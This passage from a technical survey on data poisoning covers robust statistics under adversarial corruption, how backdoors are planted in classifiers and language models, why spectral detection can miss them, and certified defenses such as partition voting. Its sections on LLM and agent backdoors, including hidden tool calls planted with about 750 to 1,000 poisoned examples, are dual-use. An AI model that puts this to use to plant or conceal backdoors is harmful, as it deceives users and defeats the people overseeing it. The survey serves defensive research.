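Above the BBP threshold, resilience does require a stronger spike. Larger semidefinite programs from the *sum-of-squares* family, which take time d^{O(t)}, recover v when θ is at least of order t(k/n)(d/k)^{1/t}, but only if d is larger than about n^t. For smaller d, d'Orsi and colleagues construct an attack that matches the low moments of Gaussian noise and prove that, under it, tests based on low-degree polynomials fail up to about the same spike strength. For example, if d = n^1.9 and k = n^1.4, the top-eigenvector method works on clean data once θ is of order n^0.45,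 ignoring logarithmic factors. Under attack, the low-degree tests fail until θ is about n^0.57. D'Orsi and colleagues also give a fast spectral method that withstands this attack when d is large enough, but they do not expect it to withstand others.

### Communities in networks

In the *stochastic block model*, n people belong to two communities of equal size. Two people become friends with probability a/n if they are in the same community and b/n otherwise, and the statistician sees only the friendships. If a and b stay fixed as n grows, some people have no friends at all, so the goal is only to guess the communities better than chance. This is possible above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, where (a−b)² > 2(a+b), and impossible below it. For example, when b = 1, it is possible if a = 5 but not if a = 4.

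Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015), in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?*, studied an adversary who knows the communities and may only add friendships within them or delete friendships between them. Although these changes all look helpful, they can make recovery impossible for any algorithm at some points above the threshold.

Their adversary looks for people with exactly two friends, both in the opposite community, and deletes those friendships, subject to some technical conditions. With a = 5 and b = 1, one friendship in six crosses between the communities. The friends of a person with exactly two friends are in the same community if neither friendship crosses (probability 25/36) or both do (1/36), which gives a total of 26/36, or 72.2%. If the adversary deletes the friendships in every case where both cross, the probability falls to 25/35, or 71.4%. Having a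 friend in common is then slightly weaker evidence that two people are in the same community, and close to the threshold even a small loss of evidence can make recovery impossible.

Moitra and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If a exceeds 20 and (a−b)² exceeds 2(a+b) by a large enough constant factor, a semidefinite program still finds the communities. They suspect that algorithms that reach the exact threshold may "over-fit" to the random model. They found a similar trade-off in a related problem, where a label passes down a family tree with occasional errors and the task is to guess the root's label from the leaves. A majority vote of the leaves reaches the threshold, while taking majorities level by level falls short of it but withstands an adversary who controls every branch that starts with an error.

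Attackers who can make only a limited number of changes do not move the threshold in the same way, even if their changes are harmful. The first algorithms to reach the threshold relied on counts of long walks through the network, which a few altered friendships can distort. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models* (2021), by Ding, d'Orsi, Nasser and Steurer, gave an algorithm for two communities that reaches the threshold even if an attacker alters a small fraction of the friendships. Mohanty, Raghavendra and Wu extended this to any fixed number of communities in *Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* (2024). Their algorithm first removes people with unusually many friends, then uses walks of a fixed length so that each altered friendship affects few of them.

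An attacker who controls fake accounts can rewire all the friendships of a few members. *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) showed that recovery remains possible above the threshold if the corrupted fraction is small enough. In dense networks, the algorithm searches for a large set of members whose part of the friendship matrix has no unusually large eigenvalue. The few corrupted members left in such a set can add little to the quantity that the algorithm maximises, so most of it must come from clean members. The same approach recovers a hidden vector of ±1 labels from a noisy matrix above the BBP threshold, even if the attacker replaces a small fraction of the rows and columns.

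The threshold still holds in both problems, but the fraction of corrupted data that the algorithm can tolerate depends on the distance from the threshold. For any fixed corrupted fraction, recovery becomes impossible close enough to the threshold.

Accuracy can also survive tampering. With k communities and clean data, the smallest achievable share of misclassified members is about e^{−C/k}, where C measures the contrast between friendship rates within and between communities. *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (Ding, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this share even if an attacker controls a similar share of the members. For example, if there are two communities and a typical member has 25 friends inside their own and 5 outside, then C = 15.3 and the error is about 0.05%, so the attacker may control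 only about one member in 2,000.

With k communities, the algorithm needs a signal of order k² log k, close to the threshold of k². The best earlier algorithm that could handle corrupted members needed k^102. For ten communities, ignoring constants, the requirement falls from 10^102 to about 230.

### Message passing

*Approximate message passing* is a family of fast algorithms for finding a hidden vector in a noisy matrix. Each step multiplies the current guess by the matrix and then applies a function to every coordinate. For example, if the hidden vector has no negative entries, the function can set negative coordinates to zero. In many spiked models, these algorithms achieve the best possible accuracy.

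Approximate message passing is also fragile. *Semidefinite programs simulate approximate message passing robustly* (Ivkov and Schramm, 2023) shows this with a simple example. A 10,000 × 10,000 noise matrix whose entries have standard deviation 0.01 has a top eigenvalue of about 2. The attacker picks 5% of the coordinates and adds 0.01 to every entry in the 500 × 500 block where their rows and columns meet. This creates an eigenvalue of about 5, and the algorithm converges to the attacker's block.

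Their first remedy was a semidefinite program that reproduces the output message passing would give on the clean matrix. The fraction of corrupted coordinates it can tolerate shrinks as the matrix grows, and they call its running time "laughably impractical". It also applies only when the clean matrix is pure noise, with no hidden vector.

Ivkov and Schramm (2026) removed these limitations in *Easy, robust approximate message passing for planted spike models*. The top eigenvector of the uncorrupted matrix spreads its weight over many coordinates, because the entries of the hidden vector are drawn independently from a distribution with light tails. If the observed top eigenvector puts too much weight on a few coordinates, the algorithm picks one of the heaviest at random, favouring those with more weight, and deletes its row and column. Each deletion removes a corrupted coordinate with probability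 at least one half, much as in the filter. After this cleaning, ordinary message passing works if it is given a good starting point.

Here both the algorithm and the threshold survive, although the guarantee is weak near the threshold. Let λ be the strength of the hidden spike, scaled so that the BBP threshold is 1. The clean top eigenvalue is then λ̃ = λ + 1/λ. For a hidden vector of random ±1 entries, the squared overlap between the recovered vector and the clean top eigenvector is at least

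1 − Cε log(1/ε) · (λ̃/(λ̃−2))³,

where C is a constant and ε is the corrupted fraction. The last factor is 16 at λ = 3 and about 2,200 at λ = 1.5. With 5% corruption, the bound is positive only when λ exceeds about 4, even if C is as small as 1.

All this assumes that the attacker is confined to one block. In the pure-noise case, an attacker who can alter entries anywhere can make the output impossible to recover. If the entries are random signs, each row sum is typically of order √n, so the attacker can make every row sum zero by setting about √n entries per row to zero. No algorithm can then reconstruct the original row sums, which the first step of message passing computes. It is an open question whether a hidden spike would make recovery possible against this attacker.

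### Testing a covariance matrix

Contamination raises the number of samples needed for covariance testing, even with unlimited computation. The task is to decide whether mean-zero Gaussian data in d dimensions have identity covariance or a covariance Σ that differs from the identity by more than 1/2 in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Σ − I). With clean data, this takes on the order of d samples, far fewer than the d² needed to estimate Σ. In *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) prove that under Huber contamination, with any fixed fraction of poisoned data, testing also requires on the order of d² samples. In 500 dimensions, ignoring constants, the requirement rises from 500 samples to 250,000.

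In their hard case, 90% of the points come from N(0, I + A) and the 10% that are poison come from N(0, I − 9A), where A is a random symmetric matrix. The overall covariance is 0.9(I + A) + 0.1(I − 9A) = I. As with the flattened cloud, the poison cancels the signal in the covariance, but now in every direction at once. A signal in a single direction would not give this lower bound, because a robust test can find it with order d points. The matrix A has about d²/2 free entries, so the signal can take far more forms. In 500 dimensions, the entries of A need to be only about 0.001 for a difference of 1/2, and the clean variance changes by at most about 5% in any direction.

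Estimating Σ takes order d² points with or without contamination, so contamination removes only the advantage of testing over estimation. In mean testing, contamination also raises the required sample size, but to a level that depends on ε and the size of the mean.

Testing the mean is also harder when the covariance is unknown. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) proves that low-degree tests then fail with far fewer than d²ε² points, however large the mean is relative to the clean spread. For d = 10,000 dimensions and a poisoned fraction of ε = 5%, that is 250,000 points.

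### How far certificates explain robustness

d'Orsi and colleagues attribute robustness to certificates. A fragile algorithm finds the answer by exploiting details of the random model, while a robust one also proves a bound that small changes cannot upset. This explains the results for sparse directions well, and it fits the filter, whose certificate bounds the error in the mean.

Certification works less well for networks. The natural quantity to certify is the smallest number of friendships between two equal halves of the network. But Mohanty and colleagues point out that near the Kesten–Stigum threshold, even a purely random network can be split in half with fewer crossing friendships than there would be between the true communities. The split with the fewest crossing friendships may therefore be unrelated to the communities, and certifying it would be of little use.

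Certifying a maximum can also be harder than finding a vector that nearly attains it. For a random symmetric matrix W, scaled as in the message-passing example, the largest value of xᵀWx over vectors with entries ±1/√n is about 1.52. If a widely believed conjecture holds, message passing can get as close to this value as desired. The basic semidefinite program certifies only an upper bound of 2, and much larger programs of the same type do no better. Ivkov and Schramm's 2023 program doesn't need to certify a maximum because it uses statistics of the clean model instead, so in that case knowledge of the model helped make the algorithm robust.

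A broader explanation is that the robust algorithms rely on properties of clean data that the permitted changes cannot imitate or destroy, such as moderate eigenvalues in every large subset. A certificate is one way to use such a property. In covariance testing with too few points, no property of the sample reliably separates the two cases, so no algorithm can succeed.

### Which of these attackers poisons a training set?

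Someone who poisons a training set replaces only a few whole rows of the n × d data matrix. The attacker in the sparse problem instead changes every row slightly, which is more like distributing a subtly altered copy of an entire public dataset.

Corrupting network members is a closer match to data poisoning. In an n × n table of similarities between training examples, replacing εn examples changes εn rows and the matching columns. However, the theorems assume independent noise in each entry, and similarities computed from the same examples depend on one another. Ivkov and Schramm's attacker, who can change only the entries between corrupted members, is too weak for this comparison because a poisoned example also changes its similarity to every clean example.

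Even a theorem that covered such a table would not show that poison above the BBP threshold must be visible, because the threshold that survives tampering applies to a pattern in the clean data.

Covariance testing under Huber contamination describes a poisoned training set, at least for Gaussian data, and so does robust sparse mean estimation. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) uses certificates for sparse directions inside a filter for robust sparse mean estimation, and computes them in time roughly quadratic in the dimension. The filter then needs to check only whether some sparse direction has too much variance.

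## Does accurate estimation or detection make the trained model safe?

Most of the theorems so far concern the data, but a deployed model's response to a trigger also depends on how the model was trained. Granziol and Flynn trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a poison fraction of 0.1%. The attack worked 2.4% of the time at a learning rate of 0.01 and 77.2% of the time at 0.03. The attack on the data was the same, so analyzing the images alone could not have predicted the difference.

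### A backdoor below the threshold

Ridge regression fits a weight vector w by least squares, with a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. In Granziol and Flynn's model the inputs are pure Gaussian noise, half labelled +1 and half −1, so there is no pattern to learn from the clean data. The attacker takes some of the points labelled −1, equal to a share ε of the whole dataset, adds δv to each and relabels them +1. At test time the attacker adds δv to a fresh input and succeeds if the model's output is positive, which happens half the time without poison.

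When n and d grow in proportion, the output on a triggered input becomes Gaussian with some mean M and variance S², and the attack succeeds with probability Φ(M/S). As the penalty tends to zero, with γ below 1,

M = εδ²/(1+εδ²),

S² = γ/(1−γ) · [1 − ε + ε(1+εδ²/γ)/(1+εδ²)²].

The published formula for M is twice as large. It cannot be right, because it approaches 2 for a very strong trigger even though every poisoned point has the label +1. The proof drops a term for the original labels because they balance, but the poisoned points all come from the −1 half. Restoring the term halves the mean.

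With a positive penalty the mean becomes

M = εδ²m / [(1+γm)(1+εδ²(1−λm))],

where m is the average of 1/(x+λ) over the eigenvalues x of the Marchenko–Pastur law. A larger penalty shrinks both M and S, so it does not reliably weaken the attack. With γ at about 0.013 and ε at about 1%, Granziol and Flynn found that it tends to help the attacker.

If an attacker poisons 50 of 5,000 points in 500 dimensions (γ = 0.1), with δ = 4.5 and a vanishing penalty, the formulas give M = 0.168 and S = 0.335, so the attack succeeds 69% of the time. The spike strength is 0.20, well below the BBP threshold of 0.32. Searching the target label separately does not help, because the spike strength among its 2,550 points is 0.39, still below the threshold of 0.44 for that label. Doubling the trigger at test time raises the success rate to 84% (the figure the published formula gives without doubling), and tripling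 it raises the rate to 93%. Neither change affects the training data, so the spectrum stays the same.

The model has hardly learned the trigger. Its weight vector lies about 84 degrees from v, with a component of only 0.037 along it. The attack works because the attacker knows v and can push an input 4.5 units in that direction. The threshold applies only to a defender who has to search for v.

It is therefore a mistake to read "below the threshold" as "harmless". The attack's success does not change abruptly at the threshold. For small ε, its value there is

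Φ(√((1−√γ)/(1+√γ))),

which is 76% for γ = 0.1. At half the threshold it is still 66%. The opposite inference fails too, since Flynn and colleagues showed that a stronger, more visible training trigger can make the attack less effective.

A success rate of 69% against a baseline of 50% is a weak backdoor, and it would be harder to change the predictions of a model that had learned real classes. The example refutes the inference, but it does not show that effective attacks usually stay below the threshold.

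### When the model learns the trigger as a feature

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a model with two real classes and one trainable feature. Its output is

w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c,

where u is the direction of the feature. Without the squared term this is a linear classifier. For rare poison, its response to the trigger then depends on ε and δ only through εδ², which is essentially the spike strength. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong, and the spike stays the same size.

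If u points along the trigger, success depends on εδ⁴ instead. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison then needs a trigger only 3.2 times as strong to keep the same success rate, and the spike in the inputs becomes ten times weaker. By continuing this trade, the attacker can push the spike below any fixed threshold without losing success. Measuring clean accuracy is also unlikely to reveal the attack, because it changes only by order ε².

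Seddik and Seddik assume that training finds the best direction for u. When they trained all the parameters by gradient descent, the overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of its maximum. In their experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets, networks that learned features needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features at every poison fraction. Their theory assumes unlimited data, so combining it with a finite-sample threshold gives a plausible argument, not a theorem.

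The learned feature may still expose the poison. The poisoned points shift by about δ² along (u·x)², which adds a variance of about εδ⁴. The attacker has to keep this variance large. A defender who analyses the trained network's features may therefore see a spike that is missing from the inputs, as Tran and colleagues did.

### The cost of suppressing the trigger

Another way to look for a backdoor is to examine the *input Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to its input. Granziol and Flynn found that a strong trigger shows up in the Hessian's top eigenvector. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) uses kernel regression as a model of very wide networks to analyse when this test fails.

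A kernel model predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. Suppose the similarity of two points at distance r is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale, and the attacker clusters the poison tightly around one point at distance r from a triggered test input. The poison's effect on the output is proportional to the similarity. The poison's main contribution to the Hessian is the squared slope of the output, which equals r²/ℓ⁴ times the squared effect. When r is much smaller than ℓ, the effect is large but the slope is almost zero. Moving the test input from r = ℓ to r = ℓ/10 raises the effect from 61% to 99.5% of its maximum and makes the squared slope 37 times smaller.

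Granziol calls such an attack "provably spectrally undetectable", but the proof covers only this part of the Hessian. The other part contains the curvature of the similarity function, which does not vanish at the peak. Near the peak, this curvature is almost equal in all directions, so it would not single out the trigger.

The proof also assumes that the network maps triggered inputs very close to the poison. Granziol argues that training tends to cause this, because the last layer of a well-trained network maps all training images with the same label close to a common point. On CIFAR-10, triggered images moved towards the target class, but Granziol did not measure how much the remaining distance affects the theory.

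The proposed defense adds a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes such as a trigger. In kernel regression, the penalty also provably has a downside. It strictly reduces the effective number of degrees of freedom, a measure of how flexibly the model can fit data, and strictly increases the training error. The defender therefore gives up some ability to learn legitimate patterns. This theorem covers only the fit to the training data. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty made the attack less successful but always lowered test accuracy. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images improved the trade-off considerably.

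### One poisoned point can be enough

The error bounds of robust statistics hold for any poison and shrink to zero as ε does. But they limit the error in averages over the clean distribution, and an attacker can train the model to respond to inputs that almost never occur in clean data.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned point can plant a backdoor. The simplest case is a linear classifier with a direction u that the clean data do not use, such as a pixel that is always black. The learner minimises

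½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label of point i and C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty. The attacker adds one point, ru, with the label +1. The clean points do not depend on the component a of w along u, so the learner chooses a by minimising ½a² + C max(0, 1−ra). If r is greater than 1/√C, the minimum is at a = 1/r.

Adding αru to any input now raises the output by α. If the outputs on clean inputs lie between −B and B, setting α = B gives every triggered input the attacker's label. Predictions on clean inputs do not change. With C = 1 and 5,000 points, a poisoned point of length just over 1 is enough, and it moves the mean of the data by only 0.0002.

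A defender could easily find this poison, as they could find poison in the unused directions that Manoj and Blum considered. When the clean data use every direction, the attacker picks a random one and makes the poisoned point long enough to outweigh all the clean points. The theorem guarantees success if its length is about nτR, where R is the length of the longest clean point and τ is a bound on the cosine of the angle between the poison and every clean point. For 5,000 points in 500 dimensions, τ = 0.2 holds with a probability of about 96%, so the guarantee needs a poisoned point about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one, which any check on length would remove.

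Much shorter points worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues used one poisoned point to backdoor a network that separates vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. The point was no longer than the longest clean image, although the test-time trigger was about four times that length. They did not study whether a defender could detect the attack.

Their theorem for ReLU networks, which set negative values in each inner layer to zero, requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The networks have no constant terms, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If x_p is the poisoned point and f the network's output, then

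f(x + αx_p) = α f(x_p + x/α).

For large α, the input on the right is almost exactly x_p, which the network has learned to label +1. The theorem thus allows a trigger strong enough to overwhelm the original image, whereas a sticker on a road sign has to work while the sign remains visible.

Peinemann and colleagues also show that the poisoned model's average error on clean inputs is at most n/(n−1) times its error on the poisoned distribution, a factor of 1.0002 for n = 5,000 points. A model can therefore have a guaranteed low average error and still contain a backdoor that works every time.

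Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, explain why poison can have so little effect on clean performance. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so if poison moves the parameters by order ε, the clean loss rises only by order ε². In the language models they trained, the rise followed a different power of ε, which they attribute to heavy-tailed data, but it still shrank with ε. They did not measure backdoor success, which need not shrink in the same way.

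### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports on 72 language models trained from scratch, some of which learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data had about the same effect at every model size, although they made up a share of the training tokens about 22 times as large for the smallest models as for the largest. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

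The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter agent. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

In one of the experiments with pretrained models, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. That paper did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The agent backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did survive such training, and it left scores on ordinary benchmarks about the same.

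If a fixed number of poisoned points is enough, a larger dataset makes the spectral test less useful. With k poisoned points among n, the spike strength is about kδ²/n. It exceeds the threshold √(d/n) only if

δ² > √(dn)/k.

The table applies this to 250 poisoned points in 500 dimensions. It also shows the term ε√log(1/ε), omitting the constant, that poison adds to the error bound for a robust mean.

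| Points | Poison fraction | Poison's term in the error bound | Mean shift needed for a visible spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.087 | 2.6 |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 0.0014 | 8.0 |
| 50 million | 0.0005% | 0.000017 | 25 |

From the first row to the last, the bound on the mean becomes about 5,000 times tighter, yet the same 250 points might still plant a backdoor, and the shift needed to reveal them grows tenfold. The table does not predict what happens in language models, because their representations are not Gaussian. Training might also give the trigger a larger δ in a bigger model. Even so, a tiny poison fraction is not evidence of safety on its own.

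### Certifying predictions by voting

Some worst-case guarantees do concern the model's predictions. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a simple method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The defender assigns each training example to one of many groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on that example. The defender then trains a separate model on each group, without any randomness that the other groups could influence, and combines the models' predictions on each new input by vote.

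An inserted example enters only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. If the lead is greater than 2k, no k inserted examples can have changed the result. This holds for any kind of poison, even if the attacker knows the grouping rule and has seen all the data. Replacing an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different group.

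The lead is a certificate in the same sense as the filter's top eigenvalue, because the defender computes it from models trained on the possibly poisoned data. It also covers backdoors, because the defender can compute it for an input that already carries the trigger. If k inserted examples caused the ensemble to choose the attacker's label, the lead for that label is at most 2k, and the defender can refuse to act on predictions with leads that small. The certificate guarantees only that the ensemble would have given the same answer without the poison, so it does not rule out triggers that clean models already respond to, such as a tennis ball in a photograph.

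For example, suppose a defender splits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images among 50 models. On one test image, 33 models vote "bird", 12 vote "plane" and the other five are split among other classes. The lead is 21, so the prediction is safe against ten inserted images. For the prediction to withstand 250, the lead would have to be more than 500, which requires at least 501 models with about 100 training images each.

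The ensemble is less accurate than a single network because each model trains on so little data. With 50 models, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine insertions, but the ensemble classified only about 70% correctly, compared with more than 90% for an ordinary network.

Splitting the training data this way would be impractical for a language model. The 13-billion-parameter models in the poisoning experiments trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 520 million, enough for a 26-million-parameter model at the same ratio of data to parameters. Combining outputs by vote is also harder for free text than for labels.

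Later methods use the votes more efficiently. *Run-Off Election* (2023), by Keivan Rezaei and colleagues, adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading labels, so models that first voted for another label also help decide the result.

Such improvements may have a limit. Wenxiao Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed the *Lethal Dose Conjecture* (2022) and proved it in several cases. If accurate prediction requires n₀ clean examples, the conjecture implies that no method can tolerate more than about n/n₀ poisoned examples in a dataset of size n. Voting tolerates a number of this order when each model trains on about n₀ examples. More data therefore helps the defender here, unlike in the spectral test. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an accurate model, a dataset of 50 million can train 5,000 voting models, and 250 insertions can overturn only leads of 500 votes or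 fewer.

### Certifying a single model

Philip Sosnin, Mark Müller and colleagues avoid the ensemble in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Gradient-based training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. For each weight, their method tracks a range that contains every value an attacker could have caused. After training, the defender checks whether an input gets the same label for every combination of weights within these ranges. If it does, no permitted poison can have changed the prediction.

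However, the ranges widen at every step. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, each batch has 1,000 examples of which one may be poisoned, and the training algorithm limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1 for every weight. The poisoned example can then change a weight by up to 0.0002 per step, or 0.2 after 1,000 steps. The ranges grow faster than this because uncertainty about the weights also makes the gradients of the clean examples uncertain. In a large network trained for a long time, they can become too wide to certify anything.

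Differential privacy, which protects tests of the mean against an adaptive attacker, also gives a probabilistic certificate for predictions. If changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^η, changing k examples multiplies it by at most e^{kη}. If clean training would give a triggered input the attacker's label with probability 1%, 250 poisoned examples can raise this to at most about 12% when η is 0.01. When η is 0.1, the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Private training usually achieves a smaller η by adding more noise to the gradients, which again lowers accuracy unless the defender has more data.
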